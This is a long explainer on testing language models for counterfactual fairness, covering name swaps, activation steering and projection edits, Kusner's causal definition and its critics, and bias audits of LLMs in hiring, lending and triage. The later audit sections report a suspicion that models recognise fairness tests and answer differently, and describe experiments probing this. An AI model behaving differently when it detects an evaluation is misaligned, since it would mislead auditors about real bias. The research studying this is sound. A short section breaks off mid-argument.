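# Testing counterfactual fairness by editing a model's internal representation of group membership

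## Text swaps, internal swaps and the arithmetic of an edit

A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as a different race, gender or nationality. Kusner and colleagues formally defined the idea in 2017, using causal graphs. Auditors now apply it to large language models because employers already use them to screen job applicants and lenders could use them to assess borrowers.

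*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses a loan application as its running example. A bank gives a language model an applicant's file, with income, savings, employment and past repayments, and the model labels the applicant a good or bad credit risk. If the name on the file is Lakisha Washington and the label is "Bad", the auditor wants to know whether the label would be different if the applicant were white. Nobody can observe the same applicant in both groups, so the auditor has to construct the comparison.

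An auditor can construct the counterfactual in the text or inside the model. In a text swap, the auditor changes a cue to the applicant's group in the file, such as a name, pronoun, dialect or college, and compares the model's answers before and after. In an internal swap, the auditor leaves the file unchanged and, while the model processes it, replaces the part of the model's internal numbers that represents the applicant's group with the corresponding part for another group. Internal swaps are newer, and the case for them depends on whether they isolate the group better than changing a name does.

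### What else a name changes

The text swap is older than language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a distinctively white or distinctively African American name. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find the names with the largest ratio of use in one group to use in the other, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that people in a street survey did not reliably recognise as Black. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés for one callback, and applicants with African American names about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can only come from the names. Attributing it to race requires a further step, and Bertrand and Mullainathan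 concede in a footnote that, strictly, they measured the effect of how white or African American a name sounds.

Social class is the obvious rival explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked it against the education of the mothers who gave each name, and found little relationship with callback rates. But employers act on what they assume about a person from the name, which birth records don't measure. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured those assumptions in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Respondents judged people with typically Black or Hispanic names to be less educated, poorer and of a lower class than people with white names. Stating the person's degree did not remove the gap between Black and white names, though the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

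Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, had 830 participants judge 228 first names, and their average guesses ran from 16 years for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. The Black names in the Bertrand and Mullainathan résumés sounded significantly younger than the white ones. Johfre found only weak signals of class, which seems to contradict Crabtree and colleagues, but she asked about the parents' education, while they asked about the person. Names may also suggest region. Barucca, Rocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Cross correlations of the American baby names*, compared the names given in each US state from 1910 to 2012 and found that the states fall into stable groups, northern and southern for most of the century. A name therefore holds some information about where a person comes from, though the study does not show that anyone uses it.

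Choosing better names helps only partly. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) reports ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics. The ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, so two auditors with different lists run somewhat different experiments. Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, but Gaddis (2017) found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that people are less likely to perceive these names as Black. An auditor who picks Jalen to weaken the signal of class therefore also weakens the signal of race.

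All of this concerns human readers, and a language model may have other associations. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had ten volunteers and four models rate the same 30 names. The volunteers judged Black-coded names to be of lower status in 56 percent of ratings and white-coded names in none. Among the models, the figure for Black-coded names ranged from zero to 93 percent. The volunteer sample is small and the researchers recruited it themselves, but the spread between models matters more here because it shows that how strongly a name is associated with class depends on the model under audit. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also distinguishes a model's associations from its decisions, since a model may link a surname to elite universities without that link affecting what it decides.

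Swapping Emily for Lakisha can also change the form of a language model's input along with the group, a problem that has no counterpart among human readers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, point out that Emily may be a single token where Emilee becomes two, [Emi] and [lee]. They checked 12 tokenizers against nearly half a million first names. Among the more common names with a clear group association, 47.2 percent of white-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, against 17.6 percent of Black-associated names, and a gap remained after they adjusted for the names' frequency and length. They then paired single-token names with fragmented names from the same group. The two kinds of name led to systematically different internal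 preferences for words such as "excellent" or "lacking" when the prompt concerned a fellowship or a job. Nayeem and Rafiei do not say that tokenization causes this, since the single-token names may also have appeared more often in the training data.

A text swap can also change too little. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed the names from résumés and added a line about the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models' decisions still differed between the two groups. Changing only the name on a real résumé would leave Morehouse in place, so the applicant's name and college could suggest different races.

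### Tokens, layers and activations

An internal swap acts on the numbers a model computes as it processes the loan file. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Cyberey and colleagues audit, each list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. It can be thought of as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

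Each layer computes a change from the list it receives and adds that change to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it. Layers also copy information between positions, so the activation at the last token of the loan file can reflect a name in the first line. The model uses that last activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. An auditor can use these probabilities to get a score instead of a yes or no. Cyberey and colleagues, for example, divide the probability of "Bad" by the sum of the probabilities of "Good" and "Bad". This score would show a shift from 0.40 to 0.45 even though the label stays "Good".

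Anyone who edits activations must choose where to edit them. Karvonen and Marks edit every token position at every layer. Cyberey and colleagues pick the one layer where the concept is easiest to separate.

### Directions, and how to find one

An auditor can only replace the group representation, the part of the activations that carries the applicant's group, if that part has a shape one can get hold of. Most of this work assumes that it is a direction. The assumption belongs to the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes in one line: an activation h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that it encodes,

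h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If an applicant's race, income and employment each contribute a separate term to an activation, one could swap the term for race and leave the others unchanged. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes activations more geometrically, as points with a position along each of thousands of directions. The distance along a direction shows how strongly the corresponding feature is present.

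Some of the earliest evidence came from vectors for single words. As *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives about the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so gender corresponded to a roughly constant step. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the hypothesis combines several claims. One is that two groups lie a constant step apart, and another is that a simple linear formula can read off the group from an activation. The vector for the step may differ from the vector used in the formula, so detecting race in a model's activations does not by itself supply the right vector for changing it. Some concepts also need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which models represent as a circle in two dimensions. For this reason, some researchers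 learn a subspace of several dimensions for race instead of a single direction.

The usual recipe for a direction is the difference in means. The auditor collects two sets of texts that differ in the group, for example short decision scenarios about Black people and about white people, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at the chosen layer. Averaging within each set gives two mean activations, m₁ and m₂. The group direction is the difference between them, divided by its own length so that the result has length one:

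d = m₁ − m₂

u = d / ‖d‖

Averaging works because incomes, occupations and phrasing vary within both sets and mostly cancel, leaving the systematic differences between the sets. Those differences may include more than group membership. If the auditor signals race by name, and the model associates one group's names with lower income, d will also contain some of that association.

Researchers compute the direction in different ways. Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation before scaling the result to length one. Cyberey and colleagues subtract the average activation of neutral texts, then weight each text by how strongly the model leans to one side of the concept. For race, they use pairs of sentences in African American and mainstream white English rather than scenarios with names, so their race direction starts as a contrast between dialects.

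### Four edits

The projection of an activation h onto a unit direction u is a single number that gives h's position along u. It is the dot product h·u, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Four operations on this number account for most of the edits in the literature.

A swap needs a second activation s, the source, from a file that belongs to the other group. It removes the target's projection and puts the source's in its place:

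h′ = h − (h·u)u + (s·u)u

Steering adds a multiple α of the group difference, wherever the activation happens to be:

h′ = h + αd

Setting to the midpoint moves the projection to the value b halfway between the two group means, so that everyone ends up at the same place:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u, where b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u)

Projecting out removes the component altogether, which puts the projection at zero:

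h′ = h − (h·u)u

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the target activation is h = (2, 5), the source is s = (−1, 3) and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The target's projection onto u is 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2, and the source's is −1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.8. The swap moves the target by 1.8 − 5.2 = −3.4 along u, which is a step of (−2.04, −2.72). The edited activation is (−0.04, 2.28), and its projection is 1.8, the same as the source's.

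The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The target's value along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction at a right angle to u, is 1.4 both before and after the edit. The source's value there is 2.6. Patching would have copied the source's whole activation into the target's run, including the 2.6 and whatever it represents, perhaps a different income or job.

The other three operations require the group means, which we take to be m₁ = (3, 5) and m₂ = (0, 1). Their difference, d = (3, 4), has length 5 and gives the same u as before. The means project onto u at 5.8 and 0.8, and the midpoint is 3.3. The last column of the table gives the distance each edit covers as a share of the gap of 5 between the groups.

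| Operation on h = (2, 5) | Edited activation | Projection afterwards | Distance moved ÷ group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with s = (−1, 3) | (−0.04, 2.28) | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| Steer with α = −1 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Set to the midpoint | (0.86, 3.48) | 3.3 | 0.38 |
| Project out | (−1.12, 0.84) | 0 | 1.04 |

Projecting out sets this applicant's value to zero, which is slightly beyond the second group's average of 0.8 rather than at a neutral point between the two groups. How far zero lies from the midpoint depends on the model and the layer. Karvonen and Marks ran into this kind of problem in practice. When they set the projections to zero, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers, so they used the midpoint instead.

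The operations also test different things. A swap, or steering of the right size, imitates membership of the other group, which is what the auditor of the loan file asked about. Moving to the midpoint and projecting out both neutralise the group representation by making it the same for everybody, and comparing the result with the unedited answer shows how much the model relied on it. A model that treats two groups differently might treat a neutralised applicant like a member of either group, or like neither.

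Cyberey and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first move each activation to a neutral reference point, the average projection of neutral texts, so that all applicants start from the same position. They then steer from there by a chosen amount in either direction. Plain steering starts from each applicant's original position. The applicant in the table began at 5.2, a little below her group's average of 5.8, and a full step of 5 moved her past the other group's average to 0.2.

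### Dose

Steering will change the output of almost any model if α is large enough, so the size of an edit needs a reference point. The dose of an edit is its size divided by the difference that a real change of cue produces in the activations. The table uses the average gap between the groups as that difference, so the dose of the swap is 3.4 / 5 = 0.68. If the source is the same loan file with only the name changed, the dose is exactly 1 for that file, because the swap moves the activation as far along u as the new name did. An α of 4 is a dose of 4, which moves the activation well outside the range that the two groups of texts produced.

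Yao and colleagues explain why the size of the step is easy to overlook. An earlier study of how models refuse requests added a difference-in-means vector at full length, separately projected out the same vector's direction, and counted both results as evidence for the same thing. The vector's length affects only the first operation, so a result from projection can't be used to determine how large a step the model would respond to.

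The number of layers edited also matters when the edit adds a vector, because the residual stream retains what earlier edits added. Steering with the same vector at ten layers produces about ten times the displacement of steering at one, provided that the layers in between do not counteract it. If the edit instead sets a projection to 3.3, repeating it at ten layers still leaves the projection at 3.3.

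Cyberey and colleagues scale their steering vectors so that coefficients from −1 to 1 span the range measured in the model on a separate set of validation texts. This is a sensible precaution, but they acknowledge that these texts may not represent the inputs of an actual audit. For example, the range measured on sentences full of gender stereotypes may differ from the range in loan files.

### The promise and the two risks

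In the loan example, an internal swap would leave every word of Lakisha Washington's file unchanged, including her name, and edit only the model's internal representation of her race. The auditor does not have to find a white name that matches hers in age, class and region, or in how the tokenizer splits it. If the model combines its cues about race into one representation, a single edit covers her name, college and dialect, along with any cues the auditor never noticed.

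The method can fail in two ways. The edit may change more than the applicant's group, because the edited direction also encodes other features (race and class, for example, can overlap inside the model). It may also miss a second representation of the group elsewhere in the model that affects the decision.

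## Law school grades and what counterfactual fairness requires

If Lakisha Washington were white, the name in her loan file would probably be different, and her college, neighbourhood and income might be too. An auditor who constructs the counterfactual has to decide which of these details to change.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a definition of fairness and illustrated it with law school admissions. The paper used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, which recorded each student's entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and first-year average grade. In the example, a school wants to predict its applicants' first-year averages without bias by race or sex. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence all three numbers through social factors, so a school that deletes race and sex from its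 records still has their influence in the LSAT scores and GPAs.

### Computing a counterfactual

To calculate what a student's grades would have been, one needs a structural causal model. It consists of observed variables, background variables that none of the observed ones influence, and equations that say how each observed variable depends on the others. In the law school model, the background variable of interest is a trait called knowledge (K), which nobody measures and which, by assumption, does not depend on race (R) or sex (S). The equation for GPA is roughly

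GPA = b + w₁K + w₂R + w₃S + noise

The LSAT score and the first-year average each depend on the same three variables, with their own weights. The equations describe causes, so changing race changes GPA, but not the reverse.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background variables from the person's record, set the attribute to its new value, and recompute everything that depends on it. Take a simplified equation with made-up numbers, in which R is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and e stands for everything else about the applicant that affects GPA:

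GPA = 3.2 − 0.3R + e

A Black applicant has a GPA of 3.1. The equation gives 3.1 = 2.9 + e, so e is 0.2. Setting R to 0 and keeping e at 0.2 gives a GPA of 3.4, which is what this applicant would have had as a white person if the equation is right. In the full model, the grades do not determine K exactly, so the first step gives a range of likely values for K and the last step gives a range of likely grades.

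Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with group A = a and record X = x,

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′ that the person could have belonged to. U stands for the background variables. The subscript on Ŷ is the group assigned in the second step. The real record and the real group stand after the bar on both sides, because they are the evidence for the first step.

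The condition must hold for each person, so it is stricter than equality on average. A predictor that strongly favoured half of the Black applicants and strongly disfavoured the other half could show no average effect of race, but Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not accept it as fair.

### Which predictors failed

The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that race and sex do not influence. The law school data contain none, so Kusner and colleagues had to estimate some. They compared four predictors of the first-year average:

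| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | the parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

Fair K and Fair Add are fair by construction if their causal assumptions hold, but they lose some accuracy. To test the Full and Unaware predictors, the researchers assumed the knowledge model was true, fitted it to the survey and generated students from it, once with their actual race and sex and once with either race or sex changed. Changing race shifted both predictors' predictions, though the Unaware predictor came closer to being counterfactually fair. Changing sex made almost no difference to either.

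The predictors seemed counterfactually fair with respect to sex because sex barely affected their inputs. The fitted weights of sex on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and on the LSAT they were 1.1 for both. The Unaware predictor would fail among applicants whose grades did depend on sex, so its passing here depends on the population as much as on the predictor.

The result also depends on the assumed equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data and that, in general, even experiments cannot rule out the wrong ones. An auditor of a language model has the advantage of being able to run the model on any file and observe its answer, but she still cannot observe what the applicant's file would have contained had the applicant belonged to another group.

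### What a text swap holds fixed

Kusner's counterfactual changes the applicant's race and everything that race causes, whereas a text swap changes only the cue to race. Either test can pass a scoring rule that the other fails. Suppose the applicant with a GPA of 3.1 applies to two schools. One scores applicants by GPA, and the other by how far their GPA is above or below their group's average, which is 2.9 for Black applicants and 3.2 for white applicants.

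| Score | Actual file (Black, 3.1) | After a text swap (white, 3.1) | Kusner's counterfactual (white, 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPA | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| GPA minus group average | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The first school passes the text swap but fails Kusner's test, and the second does the reverse because it recovers e, the part of the GPA that race did not cause. Kusner and colleagues explain in their supplement that two people with the same GPA and different races must differ in their background variables, so a fair predictor should generally score them differently. A text swap creates such a pair because it changes the race in a file and keeps the GPA the same.

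Most audits of language models use text swaps, so they measure a direct effect, which is the influence of the group on the decision that does not pass through the rest of the file. This effect matters legally. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, quote a US appeals court that said the central question in an employment case was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had stayed the same. They translate this into a counterfactual in which the group changes but the applicant's qualifications keep the values they had under the original group. Swapping names on a résumé approximates this counterfactual, with the name standing in for race.

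Internal swaps also measure a direct effect, since they don't change the file. A bank's model that used only income would pass both kinds of swap, no matter how much race had affected the applicants' incomes.

### Choosing which paths count

Many tests fall between the direct effect and the total effect, and the standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. Under Kusner's basic definition, the effect of sex through choice of department is unfair, as is any direct effect, but many people would accept the part of the gap that comes from choice of department as the applicants' own choice.

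Chiappa and Gillam (*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, 2018) therefore require only that the decision stay the same when the attribute changes along the paths judged unfair. Their method corrects the variables on those paths and keeps the remaining information. For example, if a school considers the effect of race on GPA unfair, the correction raises the applicant's GPA from 3.1 to 3.4 but doesn't change variables that race affects only in acceptable ways. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this definition is the same as the original one when every path counts as unfair.

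Someone still has to judge which paths from the group to the decision are fair. Nabi and Shpitser note that a physical fitness test may be a legitimate reason to hire fewer women for construction work but not for accounting. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers two defaults that make this easier. A sceptic rejects every path unless it runs through a "resolving" variable, such as department choice, whose dependence on the group is acceptable. A more benevolent observer allows every path except those through a proxy for the group, such as a name. Data cannot show which judgment is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal graphs can produce identical statistics even though the best predictor discriminates, by the sceptic's standard, in only one of them.

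Their test for proxies is closest to what auditors do. A predictor R does not discriminate through a proxy P if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′, where "do" means that someone sets the proxy from outside. They prefer to intervene on a name because an intervention on race itself is notoriously hard to conceptualise. The formula still covers more than a text swap does, because anything that the name influences changes with it. If employers rejected Lakisha for earlier jobs because of her name, a different name would have given her a different employment history, and a text swap leaves that history in place.

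### Swapping words

Counterfactual token fairness does without a causal model of the person. For *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues studied programs that flag toxic comments. One of these rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. Their criterion is that exchanging one identity term for another should change the score by no more than a small tolerance ε:

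|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here x is the original text, x′ is any version with the terms exchanged, and f is the classifier's score. Garg and colleagues state that they manipulate words in a text, not people's identities, and say this separates their work from the dispute over whether anyone can intervene on race.

Equal scores are not always right. A good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among comments that human raters had judged harmless, so they focused their evaluation on those comments. Few people would defend scoring a loan file differently because the name on it changed, but an auditor of medical advice has to consider whether group membership affects the correct answer.

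The researchers also tried replacing every identity term with the same placeholder, which is similar to neutralising but edits the text. This guarantees token fairness for the terms on the list, but the classifier may still discriminate based on other words associated with the group.

Many texts also contain several linked cues. Turning "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews requires changing two words. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, swaps such words together. This produces more natural counterfactuals, and the extra combinations give more chances to find a changed label. But the method can also replace words that strongly influence the classifier with their antonyms, turning "a polite white man" into "a rude black woman". If the label then changes, rudeness may be the cause, so the change is not evidence of racial bias.

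### Is it just demographic parity?

Demographic parity is a much simpler criterion that needs no causal model. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so a bank, for instance, would approve the same share of Black and white applicants. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that Kusner's definition adds little to demographic parity.

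Half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies parity. Such a predictor relies on background variables that are independent of the group, so its predictions are too. For example, the school that scores applicants relative to their group's average gives both groups an average score of zero. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the Berkeley case, provided that no hidden factor influences both sex and admission. The implication can fail without conditions of this kind. Kusner's definition allows a predictor to use the race of an applicant's mother if only the applicant's own race is protected. Changing the applicant's race would not change the prediction, but average predictions would differ between races. Kusner and colleagues reply that one should then protect the mother's race too.

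The other half is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter start from any predictor that satisfies parity, call its output the background variable, and have the new predictor return that variable. Changing the group then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the definition holds. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that calling a mathematical construct a background variable does not make it a cause.

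His counterexample is a predictor that standardises a score within each group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the score X in group A. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the predictions have the same distribution in each, and parity holds. Whether an individual's prediction would survive a change of group depends on the correlation ρ between the score that person would get in one group and in the other. With ρ = 1, an applicant two standard deviations above the mean of one group would be two above the mean of the other. With ρ = 0.5, the expected position in the other group is only one standard deviation above the mean, and the exact position is uncertain. Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. The GPA example quietly assumed that ρ is 1 when it kept e at 0.2.

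Silva has the stronger argument, since Rosenblatt and Witter choose the causal model to suit the predictor, and their claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity depends on that freedom. Their paper still makes a fair practical point, because on the law school data and two other data sets, two simple parity algorithms did better than the three from Kusner's paper in fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva replies that such comparisons mean little if the causal models are wrong. An auditor cannot conclude from equal approval rates that a model treats individuals counterfactually fairly. Unequal rates can show that it does not, but only if no hidden factor links the group to the outcome.

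### Whether race can change by itself

So far, changing a person's race has meant switching a variable from 1 to 0. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, argues that this rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. Her objection is separate from the practical problem that no experimenter can change a person's race. Experimenters can work around that problem, as Eddie Murphy did in a 1984 television sketch by putting on white make-up to see how New York would treat him, and résumé studies follow the same logic.

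A causal comparison requires the same unit under two treatments, in this case two applicants who are identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann starts from the constructivist view of race, which she says most academics and judges hold. On this view, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the categories Black and white, and these categories still shape what other facts about a person mean. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the difficulty with an applicant named Jamal who studied at Howard, a historically Black university. If his race is changed to white but his name and degree stay the same, both take on a different social meaning. The two applicants then differ in more than race, even though the rest of their résumés match.

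An experimenter who varies only the signs of race, such as skin colour or a name, therefore reduces race to those signs. But if she also varies the social facts that constitute race, she no longer has an isolated treatment. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) raises the same objection to the court's phrase about everything else being the same.

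Path-specific methods face the same dilemma. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World points out that they still switch race between white and Black at the top of a causal diagram before tracing where the effect goes. Kasirzadeh and Smart concluded in 2021, according to Rosenblatt and Witter, that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that no causal effect could amount to discrimination by itself. Calling a decision discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so it requires an account of what the racial categories mean and what fairness demands in that setting, which a difference between two outcomes does not provide.

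Silva dismisses the claim that race is too complex to be a cause as an "old favorite zombie". That may answer people who doubt that an experiment is feasible, but Kohler-Hausmann has already set feasibility aside. Kusner and colleagues give a more substantial reply, treating a change of race as shorthand for a combination of specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. On this view, randomising names changes one aspect of race, which is how others perceive it.

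Greiner and Rubin's 2011 proposal centred on perception. As Mossé and colleagues summarise it, racial discrimination occurs if people treat someone worse because of how they perceive that person's race. An experimenter can change what an employer perceives without changing anything about the applicant's life. This perception-based view is now predominant in causal inference, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), who challenge it and warn that studies based on it could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. But perceived race may not be separable from perceived class either, since a name that signals race also signals class.

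Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 to treat race as a bundle of components and to count it as racial discrimination when any component causes worse treatment. An auditor can then change a name, dialect or neighbourhood separately and report each effect. However, people can dispute which components belong in the bundle. For example, if income is included, a bank that rejects poor applicants discriminates by race, but otherwise it may have done nothing wrong.

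Mossé and colleagues accept that race cannot change while its components stay the same, but deny that this prevents it from being a cause. They compare race to a colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, although nobody can make an object red without giving it some particular shade. In the same way, race causes an outcome if a change in race, brought about through a change in its components, changes the outcome. A researcher has to state which components make up race in the model, and critics can then attack that choice directly. I

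 think this is too quick?

### Editing a representation instead of a person

Greiner and Rubin's proposal fits a language model unusually well.

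## Name and attribute swaps in hiring, lending and triage prompts

Text swaps apply the design of Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which economists call a correspondence audit, to language models instead of human screeners.

In that experiment, a white name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight more years of work experience did. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African American names, a rise that could be due to chance.

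Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected their behavior. Paper résumés removed that problem. Employers also had little reason to suspect a test, since each received at most four résumés, which differed in content, font and layout. In an audit of a language model, putting several copies of one file under different names into the same prompt makes the test obvious.

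### Audits that disagree

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured historically marginalised groups when asked for yes-or-no decisions about one person at a time. Later audits often found the opposite. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found bias in favour of such groups, four found bias against them and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that the same two models preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a set, but suggested lower salaries for them when assessing candidates individually.

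Lukk suspected that the format of the question explained much of the disagreement. He gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to indicate race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several requests side by side, the bias reversed for Asian claimants, who placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants, while Black claimants ranked level with white claimants.

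In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits almost disappeared and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concluded that comparing otherwise identical requests understates bias, possibly because the models detect the test.

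### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 nameless files per domain from AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, and put each file under 40 names, five for each combination of gender and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked files in groups of four. The models handled 40,726 requests in all.

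The researchers planned 36 comparisons. They compared three racial groups with white applicants, and women with men, in three domains and three formats. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two positive results, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/36. A lone positive result must have a p-value of about 0.0014 or less to pass. None of the comparisons passed.

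Black applicants' ratings were still 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. The lending estimate is three times its standard error, so it would have counted as significant in a study that tested nothing else. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that one could read these numbers as a small but consistent advantage, about half the size of the one Lukk found. The yes-or-no decisions give less evidence of an effect. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an overall rate of 56 percent.

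A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. For hiring, the data rule out a rating advantage above 0.084 points, just under Lukk's 0.09. The first sample of rankings was too small for a similar conclusion, so the researchers added 12,000 candidate placements after seeing the result, and disclosed this. With the larger sample, they could rule out a gap of more than 0.052 positions between Black and white candidates. In lending and triage, the study could have missed a ranking gap as large as Lukk's. When the researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings, their analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

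The two studies also focus on different groups. Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black claimants, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's main test and enlarged sample concern Black candidates. For Asian applicants in hiring, they estimate the difference between formats at −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24, which is wide enough to include a small reversal. They also allowed ties in the rankings, while the earlier audits forced an order. When they reran Lukk's original requests on their five models, both effects pointed in the published direction, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm or refute them. Their study is good evidence against large racial gaps in these models' responses to names, but weaker evidence against Lukk's explanation of why audits disagree.

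### Identical files and recognised audits

Lukk acknowledges that the models may have split the money equally simply because equal shares are the right answer when two requests differ only in the name. He counters that the models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed only in the cause of the need. But the cause of someone's need can be a reason to give more or less, so this comparison cannot show that the models treat race and gender as special.

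Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, a set of files that were identical except for an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. In a separate session, they showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request had been for, once with a list of possible answers and once without.

| Four files ranked together | Tied | Called a fairness test, answers listed | Called a fairness test, own words |
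|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same content, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different content, names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different content, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models rated files with different hobbies as equal just as consistently as files with different races, so the ties may not come from special caution about race. However, the models also called the hobby comparison a fairness test, so the experiment cannot show whether they gave ties because they recognised a test or because the files were otherwise identical. Either way, comparing otherwise identical files side by side produces only ties and cannot reveal a preference.

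Giving the models a list of answers inflated how often they appeared to recognize a fairness test. They chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from the list for 74 percent of the groups in the last row, which contained no racial or gender contrast. When answering in their own words, they almost never described the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, and never described single files that way. The models were also asked after they had decided, so their answers cannot show whether suspecting a test affected the decision.

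To disguise a ranking audit, the researchers combined files of different quality and rotated the names across them, so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. Under this design, a racial gap is visible only in the average over many prompts.

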